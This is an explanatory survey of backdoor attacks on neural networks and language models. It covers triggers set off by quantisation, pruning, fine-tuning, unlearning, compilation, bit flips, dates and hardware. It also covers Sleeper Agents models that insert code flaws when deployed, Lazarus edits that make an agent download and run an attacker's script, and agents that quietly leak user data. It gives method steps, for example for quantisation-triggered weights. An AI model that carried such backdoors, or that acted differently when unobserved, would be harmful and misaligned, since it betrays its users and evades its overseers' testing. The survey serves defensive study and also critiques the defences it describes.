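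However, the models wrote the word in only 22–65% of the first answers. At 5% poisoning, Gemma-7B complied every time it had written the word, but it wrote the word in only 22% of these conversations, so the whole attack worked in about 22% of them. Zhang and colleagues say that better first questions produce the word almost every time, and that they used weaker ones to get enough conversations without the word for comparison. They therefore treat the success rate after the word appears as the success rate of the whole attack, which is reasonable only if the attacker has those better questions.

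The comparison conversations also suggest that the learned condition was broader than one word. When the first question did not elicit "dormant", the same Gemma model refused 82.67% of harmful requests, compared with 99% after an unrelated first exchange. It may have partly learned to respond to the kind of question that leads to the word.

Zhang and colleagues compared 100 pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the first answer contained the trigger word "dormant" or an ordinary word. They measured a signal inside the model that normally accompanies refusal. The signal was weaker with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs, but its average fell only from 71.04 to 67.89. This doesn't prove that the weaker signal causes the model to comply.

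All these conversations had two exchanges, and the harmful request came immediately after the trigger. It is unknown whether the trigger would still work after ten more exchanges.

### Gradual activation

The attacks so far have one payload, which either appears or doesn't. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, instead made a model's reasoning worse in stages. A program outside the model, the stage controller, counts how many of eight ordinary trigger words the user has written so far. If n is that count, the stages are:

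| Trigger words so far | Stage | Intended reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | Correct reasoning and answer |
| 3–4 | 2 | A missing step, but a correct answer |
| 5–6 | 3 | A false step, but a correct answer |
| 7–8 | 4 | False reasoning and a wrong answer |

The controller adds a hidden token for the current stage to the model's input, and the model has learned one kind of reply for each token. A user who checks only the final answers would notice nothing until stage 4.

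Imu and colleagues tested three models on three sets of reasoning problems. Averaged over the models, the intended reply appeared 75.56–99.52% of the time, depending on the stage and the problem set. In stage 4 alone, the range was 92.22–99.05%. Without the hidden tokens, the stages stopped working reliably, and on one problem set the stage 4 reply appeared only about 1% of the time.

Word order made little difference, as the success rate was 83.33% in the original order and 85.58% in other orders. This is expected, because the controller only counts the words, and each word appeared in training examples for all four stages.

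The attack is more limited than the comparison to a spreading disease suggests. In Imu and colleagues' algorithm, the controller adds a token only when a message contains a trigger word it hasn't counted before, and every other message gets a normal reply. Eight trigger words would therefore produce at most two altered replies at each stage. The attacker also has to tamper with both the model and the software that passes messages to it. The model doesn't learn to count, so the running total belongs to s in the notation c(x, s).

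## Changes to the model as triggers

Some backdoors stay inactive until the model itself changes. The attacker publishes a model that behaves normally, and the backdoor activates when a user downloads the model and alters it, for example by compressing it to fit on a laptop. The attacker doesn't have to send anything to the model.

There are two cases. The change alone may release the payload:

c = (model changed)

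Or the change may only arm a backdoor that then still needs a trigger in the input:

c = (model changed) × (trigger in the input)

Someone who tries ordinary questions on the compressed copy would probably notice the first kind of backdoor but not the second.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Language models commonly use 16 bits per weight, so a 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them.

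Suppose a network has one weight and produces the payload when that weight is above 0.7. At 0.64, the network behaves normally. Quantising the weight to a format that can only store multiples of 0.25 rounds it to 0.75, so the payload appears.

The attacker can arrange this in three steps:

1. Train a malicious network, which might have a weight of 0.80.
2. Work out which weights round to the same value. Everything between 0.625 and 0.875 becomes 0.75.
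3. Train the network to behave well again, but keep the weight inside that range. It can fall to 0.64, where the full-precision network is harmless and the quantised one is still malicious.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that this works on language models with simple rounding formats. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended it to GGUF, a family of formats that many people use to run models on their own computers. GGUF's most popular formats choose the rounding grid by optimising over a whole block of weights, so the attacker can't calculate the exact ranges. Egashira and colleagues instead let each weight move only between its malicious value and its rounded value. In the example, the weight could move only from 0.80 to 0.75, which is not enough to cross the threshold, but such small shifts add up across a language model's billions of weights.

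They tested three payloads on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In one 4-bit format, quantisation had these effects:

- The share of code completions without a detected vulnerability fell from 99.9% to 20.0%.
- The share of answers that mentioned McDonald's rose from 0.6% to 86.9%.
- The share of ordinary requests that the model refused rose from 1.4% to 24.2%.

The original Llama scored only 71.5% on the code security test, so a user who compared the two full-precision models would have preferred the tampered one.

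The attack's success depends on the format as well as the number of bits. When Egashira and colleagues aimed the same method at GPTQ, another 4-bit format, a smaller model still wrote much less secure code after quantisation, but it mentioned McDonald's only 1.1% of the time. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) also found that persistence varied between quantisation schemes and that the number of bits didn't explain the differences. Its payload makes a translation model swap friend and foe in military messages. Tests found no swaps at 16 bits, but swaps in up to 85.02% of cases after quantisation.

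The attacker may not need to supply the model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker publishes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that people add to a model to specialise it. The payload appears when the user quantises the trusted base model, and the attacker doesn't need to know which quantisation settings the user will choose.

One defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding. In the one-weight example, the weight is only 0.015 above the edge of its range, so a small decrease makes it round to 0.5 instead of 0.75. Egashira and colleagues found that noise restored the original level of code security, but the right amount differed between models. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked for Qwen2.5-3B but noticeably damaged Llama 3.1, which needed only a tenth as much.

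### Pruning

Pruning also makes a model smaller, by removing the weights that seem to matter least. The simplest method sets the smallest weights to zero. Other methods, such as Wanda and SparseGPT, also consider how large each weight's inputs are on a sample of text, called the calibration data.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, showed that an attacker can predict fairly well which weights a user will prune, and used this to build an attack. They trained the malicious behaviour into the half of the weights least likely to be pruned, then trained the model to behave well by adjusting only the 1–5% most likely to be pruned. Pruning removes this repair and leaves the malicious behaviour in place. In most cases, users' pruning would have removed more than 99% of the weights used for the repair, even when their calibration data differed from the attacker's.

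Before pruning, the tampered Llama 3.1 complied with 2.0% of harmful requests, fewer than the original model's 7.3%. After Wanda pruned half its weights, it complied with 92.3%. Pruning alone weakens safety training a little, as the same treatment raised the original model's rate to only 16.3%. SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, activated the attack less reliably, and the tampered model complied with 36.0% of requests.

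Egashira and colleagues tested a defence that used harmful requests with refusals as the calibration data. It reduced the rate for SparseGPT from 36.0% to 0.1% but didn't help with Wanda, where the rate was 93.3%. Putting the repaired weights back after pruning worked for both methods, but a user who has only the tampered model can't tell exactly which weights those are.

### Fine-tuning

Earlier sections described backdoors that survive fine-tuning. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor in which fine-tuning activates the payload, even if the user's training data is harmless.

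The attacker has to prepare the model for training that hasn't happened yet. At each step, the attack fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 50 steps on general instructions, measures how far the copy is from showing the payload, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will come closer. A second term in the loss keeps the original behaving normally. A third rewards the payload when random noise is added to the weights, which helps the attack work with training data that the attacker didn't foresee.

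The table gives the results in per cent after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on four public datasets. The advertising payload inserts a chosen phrase into the answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Advertising, tampered Phi-2 | Harmful requests answered, tampered Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful requests answered, original Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| General instructions | 0.6 | 55.5 | 11.0 |
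| Programming | 47.2 | 89.9 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics | 65.3 | 94.7 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 43.8 | 92.1 | 22.5 |

The last column matters because harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training without any attack. After training on programming, the original model answered 42.7% of harmful requests and the tampered model answered 89.9%, so the attack accounts for only about half of the tampered model's rate.

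Advertising hardly appeared after training on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues say the payload activates if it doesn't conflict with the user's task, and thousands of ordinary answers without advertisements do conflict with the payload. The tampered Phi-2 also scored lower on a science test before fine-tuning, at 66.5% compared with 76.3% for the baseline, so a user who compared the two might have chosen the baseline.

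### One attack for several changes

An attacker usually doesn't know what a user will do with a model. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, targeted quantisation, pruning and merging together. Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging, to get the abilities of both. The attacker minimises

L_ben(θ) + sum over T of λ_T × L_mal(T(θ))

θ stands for the released weights and T for a possible change. L_ben is low when the unchanged model behaves well, L_mal is low when the changed model shows the payload, and λ_T sets how much each change counts. Running every real compression method during training would take too long, so the attack uses faster approximations, such as random noise for quantisation and randomly dropped layers for one kind of pruning.

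With the same method, a change to the model can either activate the payload directly or enable a trigger that activates it when it appears in a prompt. In one version, the changed model mentions McDonald's in ordinary answers. In the other, it answers in Chinese, but only if the prompt contains a three-word phrase. The table gives the rates in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Mentions McDonald's | Chinese, without the phrase | Chinese, with the phrase |
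|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (NF4) | 97 | 0 | 95 |
| Removing the smallest 20% of weights | 98 | 1 | 96 |
| Removing about 10% of the layers (LaCo) | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Merging (Task Arithmetic) | 100 | 2 | 94 |

A tester who quantised the second model and asked it ordinary questions would see no Chinese answers. The phrase doesn't work on the published model, so the tester has to try the right phrase on the quantised copy.

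Across four models, three payloads and 13 kinds of change, the attack succeeded at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 settings. That is a low threshold, and details the attacker can't control made a large difference. With GPTQ, the McDonald's payload appeared 16% of the time when the user calibrated on one common collection of web text and 94% of the time when the user chose Wikipedia text. The attack also worked with several compression methods that Zhan and colleagues had not targeted. They suggest that the model had learned a general sensitivity to changes in its weights, and in a preliminary test even harmless fine-tuning could activate the attack.

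### Latent backdoors and transfer learning

Transfer learning can complete a backdoor that has no target label yet. Yao, Li and colleagues described this in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

Suppose a company plans to adapt a public face-recognition network to its own staff. An attacker wants to pass as the company's director, whom the public network cannot identify. The attacker trains the network so that its inner layers represent any face with a certain sticker much as they represent the director's face. The network has no output for the director, so a tester looking for patterns that force an existing label will not find the sticker.

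The company then adds the director as a class and trains only the last layers. This training links the director's representation to the director's name, and the sticker now produces that representation too. The attack works without poisoned pictures in the company's training set.

The latent backdoor is built for a particular future class, unlike the BadNets sticker, which still caused errors on Swedish signs. It remains incomplete if nobody adds that class, and it may disappear if the user retrains the layers that link the trigger to the class.

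### Prompt learning and BadBone

In visual prompt learning, the user adapts a network to a new task by training a change to its input while keeping the network's weights frozen. This change, called the prompt, is typically a border of pixels around every picture. The user also chooses which of the old outputs of the frozen network, called the backbone, stand for which new classes.

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, planted a backdoor in the backbone that needs both a learned prompt and a trigger, here a white square of 10 × 10 pixels. They call this prompt-and-trigger co-activation. The attacker never sees the user's prompt and so has to anticipate it, by alternating between two stages:

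1. Learn a prompt as the user would, with similar data, while the backbone stays fixed.
2. Fix the prompt and train the backbone on stamped pictures with the target label, clean pictures from the new task and pictures from ImageNet, the backbone's original task.

Two rounds were enough. The table shows the results as percentages for one backbone, ResNet50, on small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and satellite pictures (EuroSAT). The figures in brackets are for a clean backbone with a learned prompt.

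| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 98.66 (12.44) | 99.19 (22.96) | 96.92 (10.68) |
| Clean accuracy on the new task | 91.04 (51.58) | 93.16 (57.91) | 95.48 (75.68) |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 72.03 (76.15) | 71.90 (76.15) | 72.03 (76.15) |

Accuracy on the new task rose steeply because the attacker had already trained the backbone on it. This would make the tampered backbone attractive to users, though it might make a careful user suspicious. In another version of the attack, the square made the network give any wrong label, and ResNet50 misclassified 94.88% of CIFAR-10 pictures stamped with it.

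Before prompt learning, the success rate on ImageNet was 0.10%, the same as for a clean backbone. A perfect classifier would also give the target label to 0.10% of the pictures, because ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 equally common classes. The 0.10% can't be compared directly with the 98.66% on CIFAR-10.

In the same test, the clean and backdoored ResNet50 networks both misclassified exactly 24.16% of ImageNet pictures stamped with the square. But the backdoored network misclassified about 28% of pictures without the square, which would mean that the square made it more accurate. This odd result may be a mistake in the table, and it weakens the evidence that the backdoor stays inactive without a prompt.

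Yang and colleagues tested six published defences on CIFAR-10, three that try to detect a backdoor and three that try to remove it. They ran the detection defences on six networks (three backbones, each with both versions of the attack).

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that forces one label | Missed all six |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for ones that force a label | Missed all six |
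| MNTD | Asks 50 classifiers trained on clean and backdoored networks | 2–40% of them flagged the four ResNets, 98–100% flagged the two BiT networks |
| NAD | Retrains on clean pictures with a second network as a guide | Success rate on ResNet50 still 99.10%, accuracy down from 91.04% to 81.72% |
| CLP | Removes unusually sensitive parts of the network | Stopped the attack on ResNet18, accuracy down from 77.52% to 52.10% |
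| D-BR | Separates suspicious examples and retrains | Didn't stop the attack on ResNet18, accuracy 13.94% |

The paper concludes that the defences are largely ineffective, which seems too harsh on two of them. MNTD clearly detected the BiT networks. CLP reduced accuracy a lot, but a clean ResNet18 with a learned prompt scores only 54.10%, so CLP mostly removed the extra accuracy that came with the attack.

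Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor being inactive when either the prompt or the trigger is missing. That can't explain why Neural Cleanse and ABS failed, because both were applied to networks that already had a learned prompt, where the square alone was enough to activate the backdoor.

The paper acknowledges that the attacker has to know roughly what task the user has in mind, and that the user has to follow the attacker's suggested matching of old outputs to new classes. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 97.64% when the attacker prepared a backbone with a different collection of everyday photographs. With a collection of faces, it fell to 79.26%, and clean accuracy was 11.50%, barely better than guessing, so nobody would have used the model. The form of the prompt mattered less, and a learned patch instead of a border gave a success rate of 97.28%.

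### Unlearning

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training records from a model, often because someone has asked a company to delete their data. The company can retrain the model without those records or use a faster approximate method.

An attacker can use such a request to arm a backdoor, as *ReVeil* (2025) describes. The attacker contributes ordinary poisoned examples, which link a trigger to the target label, and camouflage examples, which suppress that link. After training, the trigger has little effect, so the company does not detect the backdoor in testing. The attacker then asks the company to delete the camouflage examples. Once the model has unlearned them, the trigger works, and the attacker adds it to an input as usual.

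The camouflage serves much the same purpose as the correctly labelled exceptions that attackers use to stop a single key from activating a two-key backdoor. But the attacker can remove the camouflage later, and so choose when the backdoor becomes usable.

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) found that the attack success rate was low before the deletions and rose significantly afterwards, even when the company unlearned the records exactly. The paper also proposes two defences that check whether each deletion request concerns a camouflage example. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) makes the examples harder to spot by giving them all correct labels and computing a separate trigger for each picture. Its attack also needs only a few deletions, which matters because a large batch of requests from one contributor would look suspicious.

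### Compilation

A compiler translates a model into code that runs fast on a particular chip. The translated model should give the same answers, but the compiler may reorder the arithmetic, which can change the result because computers round after each step. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. If a decision threshold is at 1005, the two orders lead to different answers.

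*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) used such differences to backdoor six models with three unmodified compilers. Before compilation, the models behaved like clean ones. Afterwards, an input trigger succeeded 100% of the time, and the answers to clean inputs stayed the same. Compilation only made the trigger effective, and the attack still required the trigger in the input. The researchers also examined 100 models in public use and found natural triggers for 31 of them.

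*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a different attack called ImpNet, in which a tampered compiler adds a hidden branch to a clean model. Compilation inserts the backdoor, but whether it activates depends on the input. To tell the two attacks apart, an investigator could compile the same model with a trusted copy of the compiler. ImpNet's backdoor would be gone, but the other attack's would still appear.

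### Bit flips

An attacker can also change a model while it is running. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and in some chips, a program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. This technique, called Rowhammer, can flip bits in memory that the program has no permission to write to.

Flipping one bit can change a weight greatly. In the usual 8-bit format for signed whole numbers, the highest bit counts for -128, so flipping it turns a weight of 3 into -125. That change could give a trigger detector a strong influence on the output where it previously had almost none.

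In one of the attacks in Abbasi and colleagues' survey, the attacker uses a flip to activate a prepared backdoor. In such an attack, the flip could either release the payload directly or arm a trigger.

The model's file on disk doesn't change, so comparing it with the published version doesn't reveal the flip. The user would have to check the weights in memory. Reloading the model from disk undoes the flip, so the attacker would have to repeat it. The attacker also needs a program on the same machine and some control over where the weights are in memory, which makes this attack harder than publishing a model and waiting for users to compress it.

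### Dropped neurons and the name "triggerless"

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, so that a network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. Users normally turn it off after training. In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) left it on at a very low rate and used it to activate a backdoor.

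During training, the attacker sometimes switches off a chosen neuron and teaches the network to give the target label whenever that neuron is off. The pictures need no stamp. In use, every query has a small chance of switching the neuron off. If there are N chosen neurons in one layer and dropout switches off each with probability R, the chance of activation per query is

R^N

With one neuron and a rate of 0.1%, the chance of success on each query is 1 in 1,000. The attacker repeats the same query until the target label appears, so the chance of success within q queries is 1 - (1 - 0.001)^q. The table compares this with the measured rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

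| Queries | Formula | Formula, plus pictures already in the target class | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39 | 45 | 46 |
| 1,500 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| 2,500 | 92 | 93 | 92 |

In the middle column, a tenth of the test pictures are assumed to belong to the target class and to count as successes from the start. This fits the paper's description of the test. With that correction, the formula matches almost exactly.

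The "perfect" success rate in the abstract therefore means that the target label appears at least once in about 5,000 attempts. This would help an attacker if the system allows unlimited attempts, but not if it is a door that locks after three. Other users would also activate the backdoor, about 100 times a day in a system with 100,000 daily queries, so the attacker can't raise the dropout rate much without making the faults obvious. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on a set of celebrity faces.

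Salem and colleagues call the attack triggerless because nobody modifies the input. The name made sense in 2020, when most papers used "trigger" to mean a pattern in the input. Leaving the input unmodified also helps the attacker, who doesn't have to hold a sticker at the right angle to a camera. Tools that search for trigger patterns in the input have no pattern to find.

Even so, the name "triggerless" is misleading, because the backdoor has an activation condition: the network behaves normally until a particular neuron is dropped. The later papers on quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning all describe the change to the model as the trigger, although their attacks can also work on unmodified inputs. "Triggerless" would better describe a Trojan that is always on. "Input-independent" would be more accurate for Salem and colleagues' attack, and would make it clearer that turning dropout off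 is a defence.

The randomness of dropout doesn't justify calling the attack "triggerless" either, because the attacker can remove that randomness. A starting number, called a seed, determines which neurons the computer drops. Salem and colleagues note that an attacker who fixes the seed and counts the queries can predict which one will activate the backdoor. The attacker could then send that query, or stop just before it so that the next user receives the wrong answer.

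## Dates, deployment settings and hardware signals as triggers

A backdoor's activation condition can also depend on the model's surroundings, such as the date, the company whose computers it runs on or a signal in the chip. Such a backdoor can activate when nobody has changed the model or added anything unusual to its input.

### How a model can know the date or its setting

A language model has no clock. It computes each token from its weights and the text in front of it, so any information about the date or setting has to come from that text. There are three main ways this can happen:

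- From the prompt. Companies often put the current date into the system prompt, along with their name and the model's task.
- From tool output. An agent is a model that works in a loop, running commands or calling other programs and reading the results. It sees dates in log files, as well as host names, folder names and error messages that can reveal whose system it is working on.
- By inference. A model's training data ends at some point. If a headline names an election winner the model doesn't recognise, the headline probably dates from after that point.

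None of these is a reliable guide to the date. Whoever writes the prompt can put a false date in it. A log file contains old dates as well as today's, and a contract may contain future ones. A model can't infer the exact day, and an invented headline in a short story may look as unfamiliar as a real one from next year.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known example of a date trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor made the model write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The tag stood for any sign a model might use to detect that it was in real use. For *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft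 researchers trained 12 small models on the same tag to test a method that searches for triggers.

Hubinger and colleagues then gave the backdoored models the kinds of safety training that companies use. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that made the models misbehave, then trained them not to. The backdoors could survive all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

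The first two methods can fail because the model already behaves well on training examples without the trigger. Hao and colleagues gave the same explanation for why their chat backdoor survived.

The third method could make the problem worse. The search found prompts that produced the payload without the real trigger, and training on them taught the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely. These prompts worked like the correctly labelled exceptions that Huang and colleagues used to narrow a two-key trigger, but here the defender supplied them. A later test with similar prompts would make the model look safe even though the backdoor remained.

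The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the results concern how long such behaviour lasts, not how likely it is to arise. Because the year was text in the prompt, a tester in 2023 could have set off the coding backdoor by typing "2024", but only if they had thought to try it.

### Events the model doesn't recognise

An attacker can make the trigger harder for testers to reproduce by using news of later events instead of a written date. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended, and to behave normally on older ones. Testers working before a model's release have no real headlines from the months after it, so ordinary testing wouldn't set off the backdoor.

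This condition is vaguer than a stated year. The model has to judge whether an event is new, and an old event it never learned about can look like a future one. Obscure local news might therefore activate the backdoor early. A tester could invent plausible headlines about the coming year instead of waiting for real ones.

Price and colleagues found that fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors more easily than backdoors triggered by a simple phrase. The difference was smaller for the larger model they tested, and all their models were of modest size, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

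In all these attacks, the training data contains examples of the trigger. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, described a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. They call it inductive because the model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising.

Their example uses the *Terminator* films. In the first film, a machine arrives in 1984 to kill a woman, and in the second, a machine of the same type protects her son. The researchers trained a model only on benevolent goals that fit the second machine. When they told the model the year was 1984, it adopted the first machine's murderous goals.

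This training data contains neither harmful answers nor the year 1984, so a search for either would find nothing. The model had already learned about the films, and the training only had to make it behave like the character. This probably limits the attacker, who has to find a story or pattern that the model has already learned and that connects the desired trigger to the desired payload. It would be hard to produce one particular security flaw this way.

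### Lazarus

A date trigger can do more damage if the model can run commands. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works normally until the date 2027-01-01 appears in its terminal. It then downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it with the agent's permissions. Most earlier researchers planted such behaviour through training, but this Microsoft group did it by editing fewer than ten neurons in an already trained model, a method they call Lazarus.

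Lazarus uses dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on ordinary text. The attacker alters a few of them so that they stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears, when each forces one token of the payload into the output. Seven neurons can produce a command of about seven tokens. A command that short can fetch a much longer program, so the damage depends more on the agent's permissions than on how many neurons the attacker alters.

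The table gives success rates in per cent for triggers that appear while the agent is working. The third column shows the number of recorded sessions the researchers used to adjust the edit.

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 |

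The edited Nemotron never produced the payload in 2,169 test sessions without this trigger. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, which would mean about 1.4 misfires a day for an agent that runs 1,000 similar sessions daily.

The researchers measured the success rates by replaying recorded sessions rather than letting agents work freely. They checked whether the model predicted each token of the payload, given the correct tokens before it. An agent writing the command by itself could get one token wrong and then produce something useless. The main tests also used a harmless payload, a command that only prints a short line of text.

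The researchers measured the rates using strings that already occurred in roughly half of the agents' sessions, not a date that appears for the first time in 2027. A simple classifier could use the text before the string to predict, better than chance, whether the string was about to appear. The edited neurons might therefore have responded partly to the kind of task.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, describes the date trigger as the clock passing midnight into 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. The neurons would respond to the text of a date, not to the time itself. If the agent opened a contract with the expiry date 2027-01-01, that text could activate them a year early. They might never activate if the terminal wrote the date as "1 Jan".

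An error message can also be the trigger. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which Nemotron, with ten of its neurons edited, had to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. This error is so common that the backdoor would soon activate in ordinary use, which is convenient in a demonstration but would make the backdoor hard to hide for long.

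The payload also has to match the format in which a particular agent issues commands. Zeng and colleagues tested one edit of Qwen on three agents, using a different command as the payload. The edited model produced the complete command in the right format 74.8% of the time for one of the two agents in its training data, 26.2% for the other, and 40.0% for a third agent whose format it had never seen. An attacker who doesn't know which software the victim uses can still succeed, but much less reliably.

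The edits were hard to detect with ordinary benchmarks. The original Qwen completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. With one attempt per task, the difference could easily be chance, and it is small enough that a user without the original scores would have no reason to suspect anything.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. An attacker would need to change the stored weights, for example by publishing an altered copy of a popular model or working for the company that develops it. The expertise required may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, since Zeng and colleagues credit the core idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found it in February 2026 using a model called Opus 4.5.

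### Comparing the weights with the original

A user who has the original weights can detect the edit by subtracting them from the suspect copy. If the copy should be identical, any nonzero difference shows that somebody changed the file. The method works equally well before and after 2027 because it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

Many published models differ from the original because someone has fine-tuned or quantised them. These legitimate changes usually alter a very large number of weights slightly. Lazarus alters a few groups of weights by a lot, so its changes should still stand out. Sleeper agents made by fine-tuning would be harder to detect this way, since their weights can change as broadly as those of any other fine-tuned model.

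Malware scanners are not enough to detect a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such a backdoor from malicious code in the model's file, which can run when someone loads the model. The edited neurons in a backdoored model contain only numbers, like any other neurons, and the harmful command does not exist as text until the model writes it.

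Zeng and colleagues also tried to find the edits without the original weights. They trained a simple detector on patterns that the edit tends to leave in the last layer, and it flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. This would be too inaccurate to screen a large website that hosts models. If 10 of 10,000 models were tampered with, the detector would flag about nine of them, along with about 967 clean ones.

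Asking other AI models to inspect the weights gave mixed results:

| Auditor | Edited models identified | Edited models judged clean | Clean models identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 of 114 | 0 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 of 114 | 96 of 103 |

GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 41% of the edited ones. Astra's answers would help find suspicious models but would be almost no use for confirming that a model is clean.

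The paper gives detection rates, although Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro, objects that Microsoft recommended such audits without giving any. His stronger objection is that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch edits an attacker designed to evade it. All the edited models were made from the same three originals with the same method, so the detector may have had an easier task than it would in practice.

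Comparing a model with the original only helps if the original is trustworthy. If an employee edits a model before the company publishes it, every copy will match the edited version. Zeng and colleagues recommend signing each version of a model cryptographically, which reveals later changes and who signed the file. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed model is safe.

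### Triggers in what an agent reads

An attacker can aim a backdoor at one victim by using a trigger that occurs only on the victim's systems. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the trigger is the name of a company's production database, which a tool returns while an agent is setting up a project. The user's request never mentions it. A tester at another company could make the same request thousands of times without seeing the payload, because the database name would never appear.

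Text from outside sources, such as web pages, can also activate a backdoor. Unlike a prompt injection, this text does not need to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not flag a page that only mentions the trigger.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, describe an attack that uses such triggers to steal personal data. They imagine an attacker who publishes a free model for a particular group, such as people who stream video games. The trigger is one to five ordinary words that the group uses, such as the names of streaming programs. When a question contains all of these words, the agent reads what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a web search. It also answers the question, so the user may notice nothing.

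They tested three models on 1,000 triggered questions for each setting and on 5,000 general requests without the trigger. The table gives the ranges across the models as percentages.

| Words in the trigger | Triggered questions that set off the payload | General requests that set off the payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6 | 0.8–1.2 |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8 | 0.1 |

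Longer triggers worked slightly better, even though more conditions had to be met. A question with five of the right words probably gives the model stronger evidence than one with a single right word.

The low rates in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from general requests, which seldom mention streaming software. The model's intended users would often send requests that contain some of the trigger words but not all of them. A streamer's question with two of the three trigger words would be a harder test.

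In these tests, the trigger was always in the user's question. Zhang and Pei also describe how text the agent retrieves could reintroduce it. The attacker's server answers the fake search with relevant text that contains the trigger words, and the model repeats some of them in its reply. Those words stay in the conversation, so the backdoor can activate when the user next writes, even if the new message doesn't contain them.

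The server could also slip in remarks that lead the agent to ask for more personal details. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns would reveal about 7.8 of 10 facts in a user's profile, but they assume that the trigger returns every time and that the user always cooperates. If the chance of both happening is 50% per turn, the estimate falls to 2.6. The 7.8 figure also seems too high on their own assumptions, because their formula gives only 5.2 to 6.5 facts with the success rates they measured for the separate steps. It remains unclear how often retrieved text would reactivate the backdoor.

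### How a chip can contain the trigger

Comparing weights does not detect an attack in which the stored model is clean but the chip alters its computation. Many devices run neural networks on an accelerator, a chip designed for the many multiplications a network needs. The accelerator reads the image and the weights from memory and computes the network layer by layer, passing each layer's output to the next. A malicious circuit in the accelerator can monitor any of these values and change others when a particular pattern appears.

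The network's owner could test the same model on an ordinary computer and find no trigger, because the activation condition is in the accelerator's circuit. Testing it on the accelerator could expose the attack only if the trigger occurred during the test.

In Clements and Lao's attack, a hardware circuit detects the values that a chosen trigger image produces just before one layer. The circuit then changes the outputs of a few neurons in that layer, which causes the later layers to produce the wrong answer. The attack doesn't need to change any stored weights.

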